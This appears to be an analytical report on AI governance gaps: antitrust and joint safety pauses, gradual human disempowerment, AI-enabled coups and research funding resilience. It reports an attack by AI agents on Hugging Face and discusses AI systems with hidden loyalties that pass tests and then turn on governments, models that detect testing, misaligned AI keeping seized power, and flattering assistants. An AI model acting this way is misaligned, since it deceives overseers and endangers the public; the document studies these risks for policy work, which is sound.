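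Europe also has the Digital Markets Act, which sets rules in advance for the largest digital platforms. It covers cloud computing and virtual assistants, but as adopted in 2022 it had no category for AI models. In December 2025 the European Commission opened a case against Meta over terms that kept rival AI assistants off WhatsApp's service for businesses. According to Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026), regulators in the United States, the European Union and Britain are now pursuing companies that bundle AI with other products, and the Commission has overhauled its merger guidelines for the first time in 20 years. This work is mostly about access to customers, without which a developer is unlikely to survive as an independent company.

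The biggest American case this year concerns Hugging Face, the victim of the July attack by OpenAI's agents. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, agreed in September to buy it for $12.93 billion. Justice Department officials have asked whether the purchase would let Nvidia capture a fundamental distribution point for AI, according to NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. The platform's size makes the worry easy to understand. More than 18 million people use it and have shared at least 3 million models there, according to Nvidia figures repeated in UA.News' *US DOJ reviews Nvidia's $12.9bn Hugging Face deal*. Nvidia's chief executive has promised to keep the platform open to other companies' models and chips. Nvidia expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027.

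Officials are also looking at how Nvidia sells its chips. Mint's *Could Nvidia control how AI models reach developers?* reports that they have explored whether it offered more AI chips to customers who bought its networking equipment, which is a classic competition question. If chips are scarce and one seller decides who gets them, that seller also influences which labs can train the next generation of models, so the regulators' concern here is almost the same as the safety community's.

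Two SpaceX deals worried commentators more than regulators. Elon Musk's rocket company absorbed his AI company, xAI, in February, and on 14 August it completed the $60 billion purchase of Cursor, a popular tool for writing software with AI. AI Central's *Access Revoked* points out that the February merger put models, computing power, data and distribution under a single owner. But Musk already controlled SpaceX and xAI, so the number of independent AI developers didn't fall. Cursor mainly resold other companies' models, so its purchase removed a neutral distributor rather than a leading lab.

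Two weeks later, in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, OpenAI said that it would stop supplying Cursor because it couldn't be confident that Musk's companies would keep to its terms of service. It proposed 12 November as the cutoff date and said that Cursor wouldn't get Astra, its next model. Cursor's chief executive replied that OpenAI's models handled only about 5 percent of his users' traffic. Anthropic promised the same day to put more computing power behind its own models in Cursor, although in 2025 it had restricted a rival coding tool's access to its models when reports said that OpenAI might buy the tool. American courts seldom force a company to supply a competitor, so regulators could probably do little about any of these cutoffs even if they disliked them.

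| Arrangement | Regulator | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' deals with OpenAI and Anthropic | FTC | Report in January 2025, no order |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | UK authority | Not open to merger review, March 2025 |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | European Commission | No lasting control, 2024 |
| Nvidia and Hugging Face | US Justice Department | Questions asked, purchase still pending |
| Nvidia's sales and earlier acquisitions | US Justice Department | Under investigation for about three years |

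The table suggests that regulators notice the right companies but take a long time to act. The British authority took 15 months to decide that it had no case to examine. The Justice Department sued Google over its search business in October 2020, and a judge ordered remedies in September 2025, by which time chatbots had changed how people search. Five years is too long if a lead of a few months can settle who controls AI, though it is tolerable if AI takes decades to transform society.

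Political support isn't secure either. According to Law360's *Woodward Running DOJ Antitrust Division Alarms Observers*, Associate Attorney General Stanley Woodward took over the Justice Department's Antitrust Division without a formal announcement or consulting the Senate. Asked about Nvidia, a department spokesperson told Reuters that the department would continue to prioritize the advancement of "Super Intelligence". President Trump has disclosed owning Nvidia stock, though Reuters found no indication that he is involved in the investigation, which began under President Biden and has continued under Trump.

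### A small share with a big lead

Market power can exist without the kind of power that worries safety researchers, and vice versa. Two hypothetical situations in a market with $200 billion in yearly sales illustrate this.

In one hypothetical case, Lab A has $20 billion in sales, a 10 percent market share, and an unreleased model a year ahead of anyone else's. It uses that model only for its own research and to find weaknesses in software. In another, Lab B has $140 billion in sales, a 70 percent share, but several rivals have models just as good.

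| | Lab A | Lab B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of sales | 10% | 70% |
| Best model | A year ahead, kept in-house | No better than rivals' |
| What a regulator could do | Very little | Attack exclusive deals, block purchases of rivals |
| If its chief ordered an attack on a country's networks | Defenders would have worse models | Defenders could buy equally good ones |

A regulator would spend years investigating Lab B but might never investigate Lab A, even though Lab A's chief is the one who could do something nobody could stop. Lab A has few customers and got ahead by doing good research, which competition law is supposed to encourage.

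Lab B could still do harm. Its profits would pay for lobbyists, and if hospitals and ministries relied on its systems, it could pressure them by threatening to cut them off. Market share is a fair guide to political power here, because customers with a good alternative can ignore the threat. Cursor's users had a good alternative when OpenAI pulled out, so OpenAI's 5 percent share was a reasonable measure of how much the cutoff would hurt. If Astra could write software that no other model could, the same share would badly understate the harm.

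Regulators could come closer to covering Lab A's case by defining the market as access to chips instead of sales of models. A lab needs enormous amounts of computing power to get a year ahead, and the few companies that sell it are easy to find. The FTC's study of partnerships was a step in this direction. But even complete knowledge of who owns the chips wouldn't show regulators what a lab's leaders tell their models to do.

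Suppose 100 safety researchers work on concentrated control and 500 competition officials deal with AI. If each official contributes a tenth as much as a researcher to keeping several developers independent, the officials count as 50 researchers, and extra safety work on that problem is worth a third less than it would be without them. For the danger from a lab like A, a weight of 0.01 seems more realistic, and the loss is about 5 percent. Both weights are guesses, but it's hard to imagine evidence that would make them equal.

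### What the FTC's inquiry is about

On 30 September, one day after the White House accord on voluntary self-policing, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. The investigation is largely about safety, but its legal basis is consumer protection, not competition. It concerns possible unfair or deceptive acts and harm to consumers, and it can end in civil penalties, according to ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). Keith (2026), in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*, contrasts it with the earlier study of cloud partnerships.

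The agency opened the inquiry in the summer, before OpenAI disclosed its agents' part in the attack on Hugging Face. NDTV Profit's *US FTC Launches Sweeping Probe Into OpenAI, Anthropic, Other AI Labs* reports the FTC is expected to demand documents, seek testimony from executives and examine METR as well. Those demands could be the most valuable part of the inquiry, because the FTC can compel companies to hand over internal records that outside researchers lack.

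Consumer protection law covers only some dangers. Under federal law, a practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that no benefits outweigh. A chatbot that harms its users would fit this definition. An attack on an outside company would fit less easily, and an executive's use of a model against political opponents would hardly fit, since nobody bought anything. The ban on deception might reach further. If a lab tells customers that it follows certain safety rules but secretly doesn't, the FTC could treat the promise as misleading, which would give some legal force to commitments that companies describe as voluntary.

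### Can labs agree to slow down?

Antitrust law may also hinder safety. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay on 12 September asking the industry to slow development of its most advanced models until safety research catches up. He wrote that the government would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" between competitors. Each lab can legally pause on its own, as OpenAI and Anthropic did this summer, but antitrust law becomes a difficulty when labs promise one another to pause.

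Felstead (2026), a lawyer who specializes in antitrust and AI, had set out the problem in June in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* The paper explains that American judges assess most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. A few kinds of agreement are illegal per se, so the court won't consider any justification. Agreements to limit output are the standard example, and a joint pause is on its face an agreement among rivals to stop making new products.

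Avoiding the per se category might not be enough to make an agreement legal. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap engineering endangered the public. The Supreme Court rejected the defense as a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". An AI lab that argued that competition itself was too dangerous would be making much the same argument. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient toward pauses that follow a failed safety test, because the possible harm is catastrophic and falls largely on people outside any transaction, but labs can't count on that.

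He uses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett to show how the legal risk depends on a scheme's design. Under the scheme, developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses and tells the others, who pause work on similar models until somebody has found a fix. The legal risk is low if each developer decides for itself under public pressure, and high if the developers sign an agreement. It is in between if each developer contracts separately with the same auditor, since one developer's failed test still stops another's work. The features that make a pause credible, such as verification and penalties for cheating, also prove that an agreement exists.

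A small example shows why labs would want those features. Suppose two labs each get a payoff of 8 if both pause and 5 if both race. If only one races, it gets 10 and the other gets 2. Each lab is better off racing whatever its rival does, so both race and get 5. Now suppose an inspector catches a cheating lab with probability q, after which both labs race and the cheat gets 5. Cheating is then worth 10 − 5q on average, which is less than 8 only if q is above 0.4. The pause therefore fails if the labs avoid inspections on their lawyers' advice.

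Private lawsuits are the immediate threat, because winning plaintiffs can collect three times their damages and each member of a conspiracy can be liable for the whole sum. Within about a week of Amodei's essay, four consumers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, claiming that the companies had agreed to slow AI. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that they built the complaint from the companies' public statements. The suit may well fail, since executives can praise the same idea on the same day without having agreed to anything, but it will still make them more careful about what they say.

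### Exemption, guidance or neither

Officials were skeptical of the waiver. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that when companies ask for both regulation and an antitrust exemption, "all of my alarm bells go off", according to *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* in The Indian Express. He thinks they want barriers that would protect them from new rivals. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, objected that a waiver shouldn't let a few commercially aligned companies write the rules. The labs also disagreed with each other. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said the company had been talking to Anthropic and Google about safety for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver.

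Woodward was more open. He said the Justice Department was considering an update to its guidance on cybersecurity and that any leading lab with a concern would get a meeting. He added in mid-September that nobody had asked for one, Perfil reported in *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that AI companies had approached both Congress and regulators by early October. It describes the exemption they wanted as broad, although Amodei had called the one he wanted narrow.

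The existing guidance, from 2014, tells companies that they can share technical information about cyber threats. As Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* sensibly argues, reports of incidents, attack methods and model flaws resemble the information that this guidance covers, while talks about training budgets, release dates or the pace of development are much closer to an agreement on output. This difference is missing from much of the public argument. Former officials who say that safety cooperation is already legal are probably right about sharing warnings, and Felstead is probably right that a binding joint pause is not safe under current law.

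The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, put the question to a panel of antitrust experts in November. Most opposed a formal exemption but would welcome guidance, according to the Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026). One warned that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another argued that regulators have neither the authority nor the expertise to weigh lost competition against safety, and that letting them do so once would invite the same argument for any other social goal.

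Guidance would give companies only limited protection. The Justice Department can write a business review letter, which tells companies whether it intends to challenge a plan they describe, and the two agencies are also rewriting their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, last issued in 2000. These documents only describe what federal enforcers will do, so state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can still sue, and courts may or may not find the guidance persuasive. An existing law on joint research ventures gives partial protection, as Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* notes, but it was written for companies that want to make something together rather than companies that want to stop.

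Felstead's cleanest solution is a law that makes every leading developer stop when a model crosses a defined threshold. This would remove the antitrust problem without giving anyone an exemption, since obeying a law isn't a conspiracy. Amodei also prefers regulation, because it would bind companies that won't cooperate. But it wouldn't satisfy critics such as Ferguson, who worry that the rules themselves will keep small companies out, and in June Felstead saw no sign that Congress was about to pass such a law.

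### Does more competition make AI safer?

People who want more competition say that no single company should decide what everyone's AI does, and that buyers can leave a developer whose products misbehave. They can also argue that rivals' models would be good enough to defend against an abusive competitor. People who worry about racing say that a lab with close rivals has less time for testing, and that each extra lab is another place where something can go wrong.

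A rough model can combine the two. Suppose each of n equally capable labs has a 10 percent chance of being run by someone who tries to abuse its AI on a grand scale, and each rival has an even chance of blocking the attempt. The chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 1 − (1 − 0.1 × 0.5^(n−1))^n. Each lab also has a 0.2 percent chance of losing control of its own systems if alignment is easy, and a 5 percent chance if it is hard. The table shows the chance that at least one of these disasters happens.

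| Number of labs | Abuse succeeds | Any disaster, easy alignment | Any disaster, hard alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10.2% | 14.5% |
| 3 | 7.3% | 7.9% | 20.5% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 4.1% | 25.0% |

Going from one lab to five cuts the danger by more than half if alignment is easy, but raises it by about 70 percent if alignment is hard. The true increase would be larger because the model ignores any corners that labs cut while racing. All of the inputs are invented, so the direction of the results is more believable than their size. The first column also depends heavily on rivals being able to block an abuser, which they couldn't do to a lab like A.

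On this view, antitrust enforcement is most valuable if alignment is easy, a case that many safety researchers discount and one where a joint pause is least needed. If alignment is hard, the same enforcement could keep labs from agreeing to a pause when it would help most. Regulators can address both cases without knowing which one they face. They could block Nvidia from favoring certain labs and publish rules for verified pauses triggered by test results, and the two policies would hardly interfere with each other.

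## Which AI futures does no field cover well?

Competition regulators can help keep AI developers independent, which makes it harder for one company's leaders to abuse their models. They do almost nothing about a president with the same ambitions, or about terrorists. The table therefore rates the five fields and the safety community separately in each of six worlds. Each cell lists the numbers of the coverage tests that a field passes: it studies the right danger (1), can act on its findings (2), would act in time (3), and would still act if politics or profits changed (4).

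"Part" means the field works on only a piece of the danger. A dash means the field does little or nothing about the danger, even if it has the power to.

| World | AI labs | Security bodies | Ethics researchers | Economists | Competition regulators | Safety community |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow and ordinary | 1, 2, 3 | – | 1, 3, 4 | 1, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3 | – |
| Slow, with hard alignment | 1, 2 | 1 | – | Part | – | 1, 3 |
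| Easy alignment, concentrated control | – | – | Part | 1, 4 | 1, 2 | 1, 3 |
| Outsider misuse | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 4 | – | – | – | 1, 3 |
| Authorized misuse | Part | – | 1, 4 | – | – | 1, 3 |
| Gradual loss of human influence | – | – | Part | Part | – | 1 |

These are judgments, and some were close. In the slow and ordinary world, labs quickly fix the faults that customers notice, but only while those faults cost them money. Ethics researchers and economists have decades to study bias and job losses, and they kept publishing after American and British agencies lost interest in fairness. But they can't make anyone act. Congress, for example, let wage insurance lapse even though it worked. Regulators have legal powers, and a five-year court case is tolerable when AI changes little in five years. But a president can replace the people who run the agencies, so regulators don't pass the fourth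 test.

If progress is slow but alignment is hard, labs can change their models, but they have mostly done so after an incident. Britain's AI Security Institute has warned ministers that current safety techniques may not be enough, but it can't compel companies to act. Economists cover part of this future through Jones's work on how much to spend on reducing extinction risk. Regulators could even make things worse if antitrust law keeps labs from pausing together.

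Regulators can block a merger that would concentrate control of AI, but they can't stop a lab from keeping its best model to itself. Economists study market power but can't change it, though some want it broken up for reasons close to the safety community's. In *Is an AI-pocalypse inevitable?*, the economist Kaushik Basu notes that atomic bombs were used in war only while the United States had a monopoly on them, and suspects that the same logic may apply to AI. The comparison holds best if alignment is easy. If alignment is hard, each new lab adds a chance that an AI escapes from its owner, a risk that new nuclear powers didn't add because bombs can't escape.

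Misuse by outsiders is the best covered of the dangerous futures. Labs train models to refuse harmful requests, and police and intelligence agencies would keep pursuing terrorists under any government. This coverage fails the third test because open-weight models now catch up with the leading models in about half a year, though it would probably pass if AI progress were slow.

On authorized misuse, ethics researchers have studied state surveillance for years, but mostly after the fact. Labs get a rating of "part" because Anthropic refused to allow the Pentagon two uses of its models, a limit that lasts only until the government finds another supplier. The safety community passes the third test in most rows because it starts work before the harm occurs. It never passes the second test, because it can't compel anybody, or the fourth, because one funder supplies so much of its money.

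The people who study authorized misuse, or the gradual loss of influence as a whole, cannot act on it. If AI develops slowly and alignment is hard, only the labs can act, and they have the most to gain from deciding that alignment is easy. A reader who disagreed with five or six of the marks would probably still rate these three rows weakest.

### When institutions stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control of their civilization without any AI system trying to take it. Institutions serve people partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting or by choosing what to buy. But Kulveit and colleagues think institutions' dependence on people may matter more. No economy, culture or state has ever been able to run without people, so one that ruined its people eventually ruined itself. AI could remove that dependence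 one job at a time.

Consumers account for about 70 percent of spending in the American economy, and workers have received about 60 percent of national income for over a century. Firms have good reasons to replace workers with AI. They can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power, and they don't have to pay it a minimum wage. A company that insists on human supervision will be slower than a rival that doesn't. Expecting automation also speeds it up, because students who think software will soon do translation won't train as translators, and then the software is needed.

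People could live comfortably even as their share of the economy shrinks. Suppose households buy 70 of the 100 units that an economy produces. Output then rises to 1,000 and household purchases double to 140. Households have twice as much, but their share of demand has fallen from 70 percent to 14 percent, and companies mostly make things for other companies' machines. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, firms run by AI outbid people for land and energy until many can't afford necessities.

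The process can start well before AI works alone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, suggests that workers will first compete against teams that pair a person with an AI assistant. If those teams win on efficiency and the person mostly accepts what the assistant proposes, important work may already drift away from what people value.

Culture depends on people too. Kulveit and colleagues treat ideas, customs and stories as rivals that spread or die out. A doctrine that led its followers to starve would disappear with them, which limits how harmful a lasting doctrine can be. Once AI systems write, pass on and consume culture, a doctrine can survive without human followers. AI can also test versions of a message far faster than people learn to resist it.

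Their example is Sydney, a hostile, moody character that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Journalists and users wrote about it, and their writing ended up in the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then bring out something similar in Llama 3.1 405B, a model from a different company. Sydney is a pattern that spread partly because machines reproduce it easily, but it did little harm, and one chatbot character is weak evidence for a theory of culture.

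States need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and each role gives people some power. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and a government that needs skilled workers has to educate them. Rentier states, which rely on income such as oil revenue, depend less on their citizens and tend to be less accountable to them. A government funded by taxes on AI companies would resemble a rentier state, and it could also use AI to predict and stop protests. Elections might continue while politicians asked AI systems which laws to pass.

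It is less clear how bad that would be. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026), which proposes taxing the units of text that AI models process, uses the same comparison and says most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, where oil has paid for public jobs and health care. Citizens there generally have enough food but lack a say in government. So oil states are better evidence for the relative kind of disempowerment than for the absolute kind. They also still need human soldiers, and an AI-run state might not.

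### How each failure worsens the others

We usually expect the state to restrain companies and public opinion to restrain the state. Kulveit and colleagues answer that influence among the three can also do harm. Tobacco companies used their money for decades to shape both laws and attitudes to smoking. AI companies could do the same to speed up automation, which would give them more money to spend on further influence.

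A sensible fix for one problem can create another. If AI takes people's wages, the state can tax the machines and pay everyone an income. But citizens who live on those payments can no longer pressure the government by withholding taxes or labor, and the government can pressure them by withholding the payments. If AI floods a country with propaganda, the state can regulate it, but then the state decides what people hear. Giving voters more power over the state helps only if propaganda hasn't already won them over.

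The "part" in the last row of the table therefore overstates the coverage. Economists' remedies for lost wages would assume that the government keeps its promises. Ethics researchers would address manipulation by asking for regulators with more power. Each group might do its own part well and leave the next one weaker. Labs can't do much either. According to *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), managing a gradual loss of control would mostly have to happen downstream, in how society adopts AI and whether people can still meet their basic needs.

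Some later work tries to identify where the trouble starts. *Memetic Capture* (2026) puts culture first, because culture is where people form the values they use to govern everything else. As evidence, it claims that recommendation algorithms have already shifted elections and made politics more extreme, but it cites a 2014 essay that predates most of the elections people worry about. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) blames where governments direct their attention. In its scenario, set around 2049, officials rush emergency relief to a visibly collapsing industry while nobody deals with people's slow loss of a role in the economy. The scenario isn't evidence that governments will behave that way, but it describes how a field could work hard throughout and still fail the test of acting in time.

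*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) scores people's influence from 0 to 1 and separately assesses whether a loss of influence is permanent, meaning that no realistic way to restore it remains. A score of 0.2 may be temporary in a country that still holds fair elections, but permanent in one where an automated police force stops every protest.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest measures that would show the decline early, such as AI's share of national income, the share of major company decisions made by AI, and how complicated laws have become. They also suggest taxing AI revenue, restricting AI systems from owning assets and giving people AI delegates to argue for their interests. They expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, because countries that accept them fall behind those that don't. They admit that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process.

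### Would everyone lose power, or only most people?

*Gradual Disempowerment* is about humanity as a whole. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on an online forum, accepts much of its description but denies that everyone would lose. It argues that when AI does all the work, people stop earning wages, but AI systems don't earn anything either unless somebody gives them property rights, so the income goes to the people who own the machines. Those owners would also be the customers culture has to please. Heads of state and of AI companies could ask an honest AI whether they were about to lose control, and there are few enough of them to make a deal.

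The critic expects a few people to end up with nearly all the power, and guesses that a future where alignment is solved and everybody still loses power is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

Owning capital may not protect people for long, however. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, which was in a strong position when the industrial revolution began but lost power to entrepreneurs. If an owner's wealth grows by 5 percent a year in an economy that grows by 20 percent, the owner's share of the economy falls by 93 percent in twenty years. To keep that share, the owner has to hold the assets that grow fastest, and those may be the ones people understand least. One of Kulveit's coauthors made the related point in a forum discussion that chief executives already don't know much of what goes on in their companies,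 and that one who does notice harm can't stop it alone if all the competitors are doing the same thing.

The critic then tries to build a better version of the argument, in which about twenty companies lead in AI and hundreds of smaller firms adapt their models. The AI doesn't seek power but isn't fully aligned. Customers come to prefer assistants that flatter them and play down distant risks, and people who refuse such assistants lose ground to those who use them. The critic finds this more convincing but doubts that AI would stay half-aligned for years, since people would put millions of AI systems to work on alignment.

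This criticism seriously weakens the claim that everyone would lose, but it weakens the rest of the argument much less. For most people it hardly matters whether they lose their influence to machines or to a few thousand owners. The difference does matter for coverage. If some people keep power, they can be identified, and the problem becomes more like concentrated control, which regulators have at least some tools to address.

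The critic also thinks the work can wait. A coup may be over before anyone can respond, whereas a gradual loss gives people time to study it, with help from better AI. But while they wait, the people who want a remedy may lose the means to get one. *Token Taxes* therefore argues that a tax on AI has to pass before governments lose their incentive to look after citizens. In the tax example from the discussion of economists, wages supply 82 percent of government revenue before AI triples output and 14 percent afterward, so a taxpayers' revolt would threaten the government much less after the change.

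Probability estimates vary too much to settle this. David Duvenaud, also a co-author of the paper, has estimated a 70 to 80 percent chance that humanity loses much of what it values by 2100. A participant in the forum discussion put the combined chance of gradual disempowerment, extreme concentration of power and the loss of democracy at about 40 percent, and the chance of a direct takeover by scheming AI at about 10 percent.

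### Seizing power with AI

Unlike a gradual loss of influence, a coup requires someone who sets out to seize power. *AI-Enabled Coups*, which Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar published in April 2025, is about how a small group could use AI to take over a state, including an established democracy. Davidson, a senior research fellow at Forethought, said in *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), an AXRP podcast interview about the paper, that he had worked on how fast AI might improve before he turned to coups.

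A coup that needs fewer people is easier to keep secret. Suppose each person in a plot has a 10 percent chance of exposing it. A plot of twenty stays secret 12 percent of the time, and a plot of three stays secret 73 percent of the time. AI could shrink the plot in three ways:

- A head of state or a general replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only one person.
- The head of an AI project builds a hidden loyalty into its systems. Military robots, for example, could pass every security test and turn on the government after the army has deployed them.
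- A few insiders keep the best AI to themselves and use its skill at hacking, planning, persuasion or weapons design until nobody can oppose them.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose safeguards for each, and all of them depend on AI companies or governments.

| Safeguard | Who has to adopt it | Where it stood in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Rules that stop models from helping anyone seize power | AI companies | Companies write and enforce their own rules |
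| Audits for hidden loyalties | AI companies and their auditors | The White House accord promises outside auditors but has no legal force |
| Sharing the most capable systems with several parties | AI companies | Companies choose whom to share with |
| Principles for the government's own use of AI | Governments | The Pentagon wants any lawful use |
| Buying critical systems from several suppliers | Governments | CNAS recommended at least two developers |

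These safeguards would restrain the same people who have to adopt them. Those people may still agree to them, because nobody knows in advance who will be in a position to stage a coup. If one of five equally strong rivals ends up on top, each has a four in five chance of living under one of the others. Most of them should therefore prefer rules that bind everyone, as long as they agree before one of them pulls ahead. Legislators and judges have even more reason to, since they would probably lose their jobs in a coup.

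The proposal to share the strongest systems with more parties would add protection against insiders, but it would also give outsiders more places to steal the systems from. The proposed audits for hidden loyalty would have to find something that a skilled developer deliberately hid, in a model that may recognize when it is being tested. That is about as hard as finding hidden misalignment and needs many of the same tools, so a lab that studies how to detect deception in its models is already doing some of this work, even if unintentionally.

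The scenario is least plausible where it depends on physical force. An army of robots takes years to build, and other governments and most citizens would see it. If AI progress were slow, they would have time to object, and several countries would have AI of similar quality. The insiders' route, through hacking and planning, needs much less hardware but a bigger lead in AI, so it is mainly a danger if progress is fast.

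Coups also matter if alignment is hard. A commenter on the paper pointed out that plotters can't easily use other people to check their AI, because those people might expose them. The plotters would have to trust the AI to seize power for them, so a misaligned system could very easily keep that power.

### Who keeps working after a false alarm?

If AI progresses slowly and alignment is hard, researchers will have to keep working, possibly for decades, on a problem that hasn't yet caused a disaster. By then, many people will have heard warnings about the late 2020s, and Toby Ord expects that those who gave them may have lost their standing.

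Much of that loss would be unfair. Basu's column reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, sees a more than 10 percent chance that AI kills everyone within a decade. If the chance is exactly 10 percent, there is a 90 percent chance that the decade passes without the disaster. Someone who thought it equally likely that Hubinger was right and that there was no risk at all should lower the probability that he was right from 50 percent to 47 percent after a quiet decade, but journalists would probably just report that he was wrong.

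A decade without an AI disaster should also make some dangers seem less likely and others more likely. Suppose we start with equal odds on three views, which are that AI is dangerous soon, with a 10 percent chance of disaster each year, that it is dangerous only after ten years, and that it is never dangerous. After ten quiet years, the probability of the first view falls from 33 to 15 percent, and the probability of the second rises from 33 to 43 percent. Someone who funded alignment research because of the late danger should now fund more of it. A donor or minister who treats "AI risk" as one claim would see a failed prediction and fund less.

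Labs would keep doing the alignment work that sells products, but they would do little on a hard problem that stayed hidden from customers. The British institute depends on ministers being willing to listen, which is more likely just after an attack. University researchers with permanent jobs are the most durable group, but Silva's count suggests that few people anywhere publish on scheming or control, and professors can't train more researchers without grants.

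The safety community's donors don't face elections, which helps keep its funding stable, but the news can still influence them. If disappointment shrank McAleese's count of about 1,100 people by 10 percent a year, fewer than 400 would be left after a decade. AI research has lost funding to disappointment before. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reported to the British government that AI had failed to deliver what its researchers had promised, and most British universities lost their public funding for it.

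The best protection is probably money committed before attitudes change, such as an endowed professorship or a ten-year grant. But a funder who has promised money until 2036 can't move it to an emergency in 2028. This is another reason funders who expect fast progress make too few of these commitments, though their choice is right from their point of view.

### Can several fields fail at once?

Marks in several columns of a row should reassure a funder only if those fields fail independently, and one government can weaken many of them. In less than two years, the Trump administration has curbed the American testing institute and put a political appointee in charge of the Justice Department's antitrust work. The federal government is also the largest funder of research at American universities, so its decisions can affect ethics researchers and economists too.

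Three of the fields in the table also share a private funder. Coefficient Giving has paid for work on military AI, economics and safety, so all three would lose some funding if it changed its mind about AI.

Suppose three fields cover a danger, and each has a 20 percent chance of ceasing to cover it within ten years. If they fail independently, the chance that all three stop is 0.8 percent. Now suppose half of each field's risk comes from the same source, a 10 percent chance that a hostile government stops all three. The chance of losing all three is then about 10 percent, nearly thirteen times as high, even though each field's own risk is still 20 percent.

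If each field does as much effective work as the safety community, and returns are logarithmic, the shared risk raises the average value of one more safety researcher by only about 13 percent. But when none of the three fields is working, that researcher is worth four times as much as when all three are. So for a safety funder, the shared risk is a fairly weak reason to hire more people now and a better reason to keep money and trained people in reserve.

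There are good reasons to think the fields are less vulnerable to political change than this suggests. Britain increased its institute's funding while the US government was curbing its own, and the Justice Department's investigation of Nvidia has continued under a new president. State attorneys general can also sue when federal enforcers won't.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, makes a more general case for resilience. He objects that Kulveit and colleagues, and Kasirzadeh in her account of accumulating harms, include only feedback that makes things worse. The societies they describe move toward catastrophe without meaningful opposition, he argues, while real societies argue, organize and sometimes reverse course. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of a new technology opening a door, with people deciding whether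 to walk through it.

The complaint about the scenarios is fair, and strikes or a political backlash would probably interrupt a quiet slide. But Jedlička doesn't expect the interruption to be gentle. People act on what they believe is coming, as when customers ruin a sound bank by rushing to withdraw their money. He thinks the expectation of very powerful AI could cause a social rupture before the AI exists. That could bring in a government that closes institutes and cuts university budgets at the same time, so institutes and universities would still share a risk.

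The independence also varies across the table. It is real for outsider misuse, because dozens of countries have police forces and laboratories that track disease, and strong reasons to cooperate. For authorized misuse, courts, newspapers and universities in the country concerned do most of the restraining, and a would-be autocrat goes after them first. Foreign researchers could keep publishing, but they can't vote or sue there. Coverage is therefore most likely to fail all at once for authorized misuse, one of the rows where it is already thinnest.

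### New work on the gaps

Very few people worked on these gaps before 2025. One gap is the danger that AI derails how people think and decide together. According to a 2023 memo for a meeting of effective altruism leaders, all the work on it that took very fast technological progress into account had totaled less than ten person-years.

Research has picked up since then. *AI-Enabled Coups* and *Gradual Disempowerment* have nine authors in total, six of them on the second paper. Those six list seven affiliations, including Charles University in Prague, the University of Toronto and a British government research agency, so the subject isn't confined to safety nonprofits. Kulveit and colleagues presented a version of *Gradual Disempowerment* at ICML 2025, one of the largest machine learning conferences, and most of the responses cited here are from 2026. CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've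 never heard of* has since explained the idea to a general audience. It quotes Jay Chooi, who runs a company that measures what robots can do and whose top worry is gradual disempowerment.

Hard alignment has attracted the most public money of the three. The AI Security Institute opened its Alignment Project in July 2025 with about £15 million for outside researchers. That is around twice the annual budget of its American counterpart, though the grants run for more than a year. The project suits a future in which AI advances slowly, because it funds university groups that may keep working on the subject after their grants end. However, it still depends on government support.

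Authorized misuse and gradual disempowerment have no comparable public fund and no published headcount. Forethought, the best-known group working on coups, is small. Forty full-time people on the two problems together seems a generous guess, and that would be under 4 percent of the safety community, though a big increase on 2023. Nearly all of these people write papers, but someone also has to put the safeguards against coups into contracts, procurement rules and laws, and a statistics office has to collect Kulveit and colleagues' measures of human influence every year.
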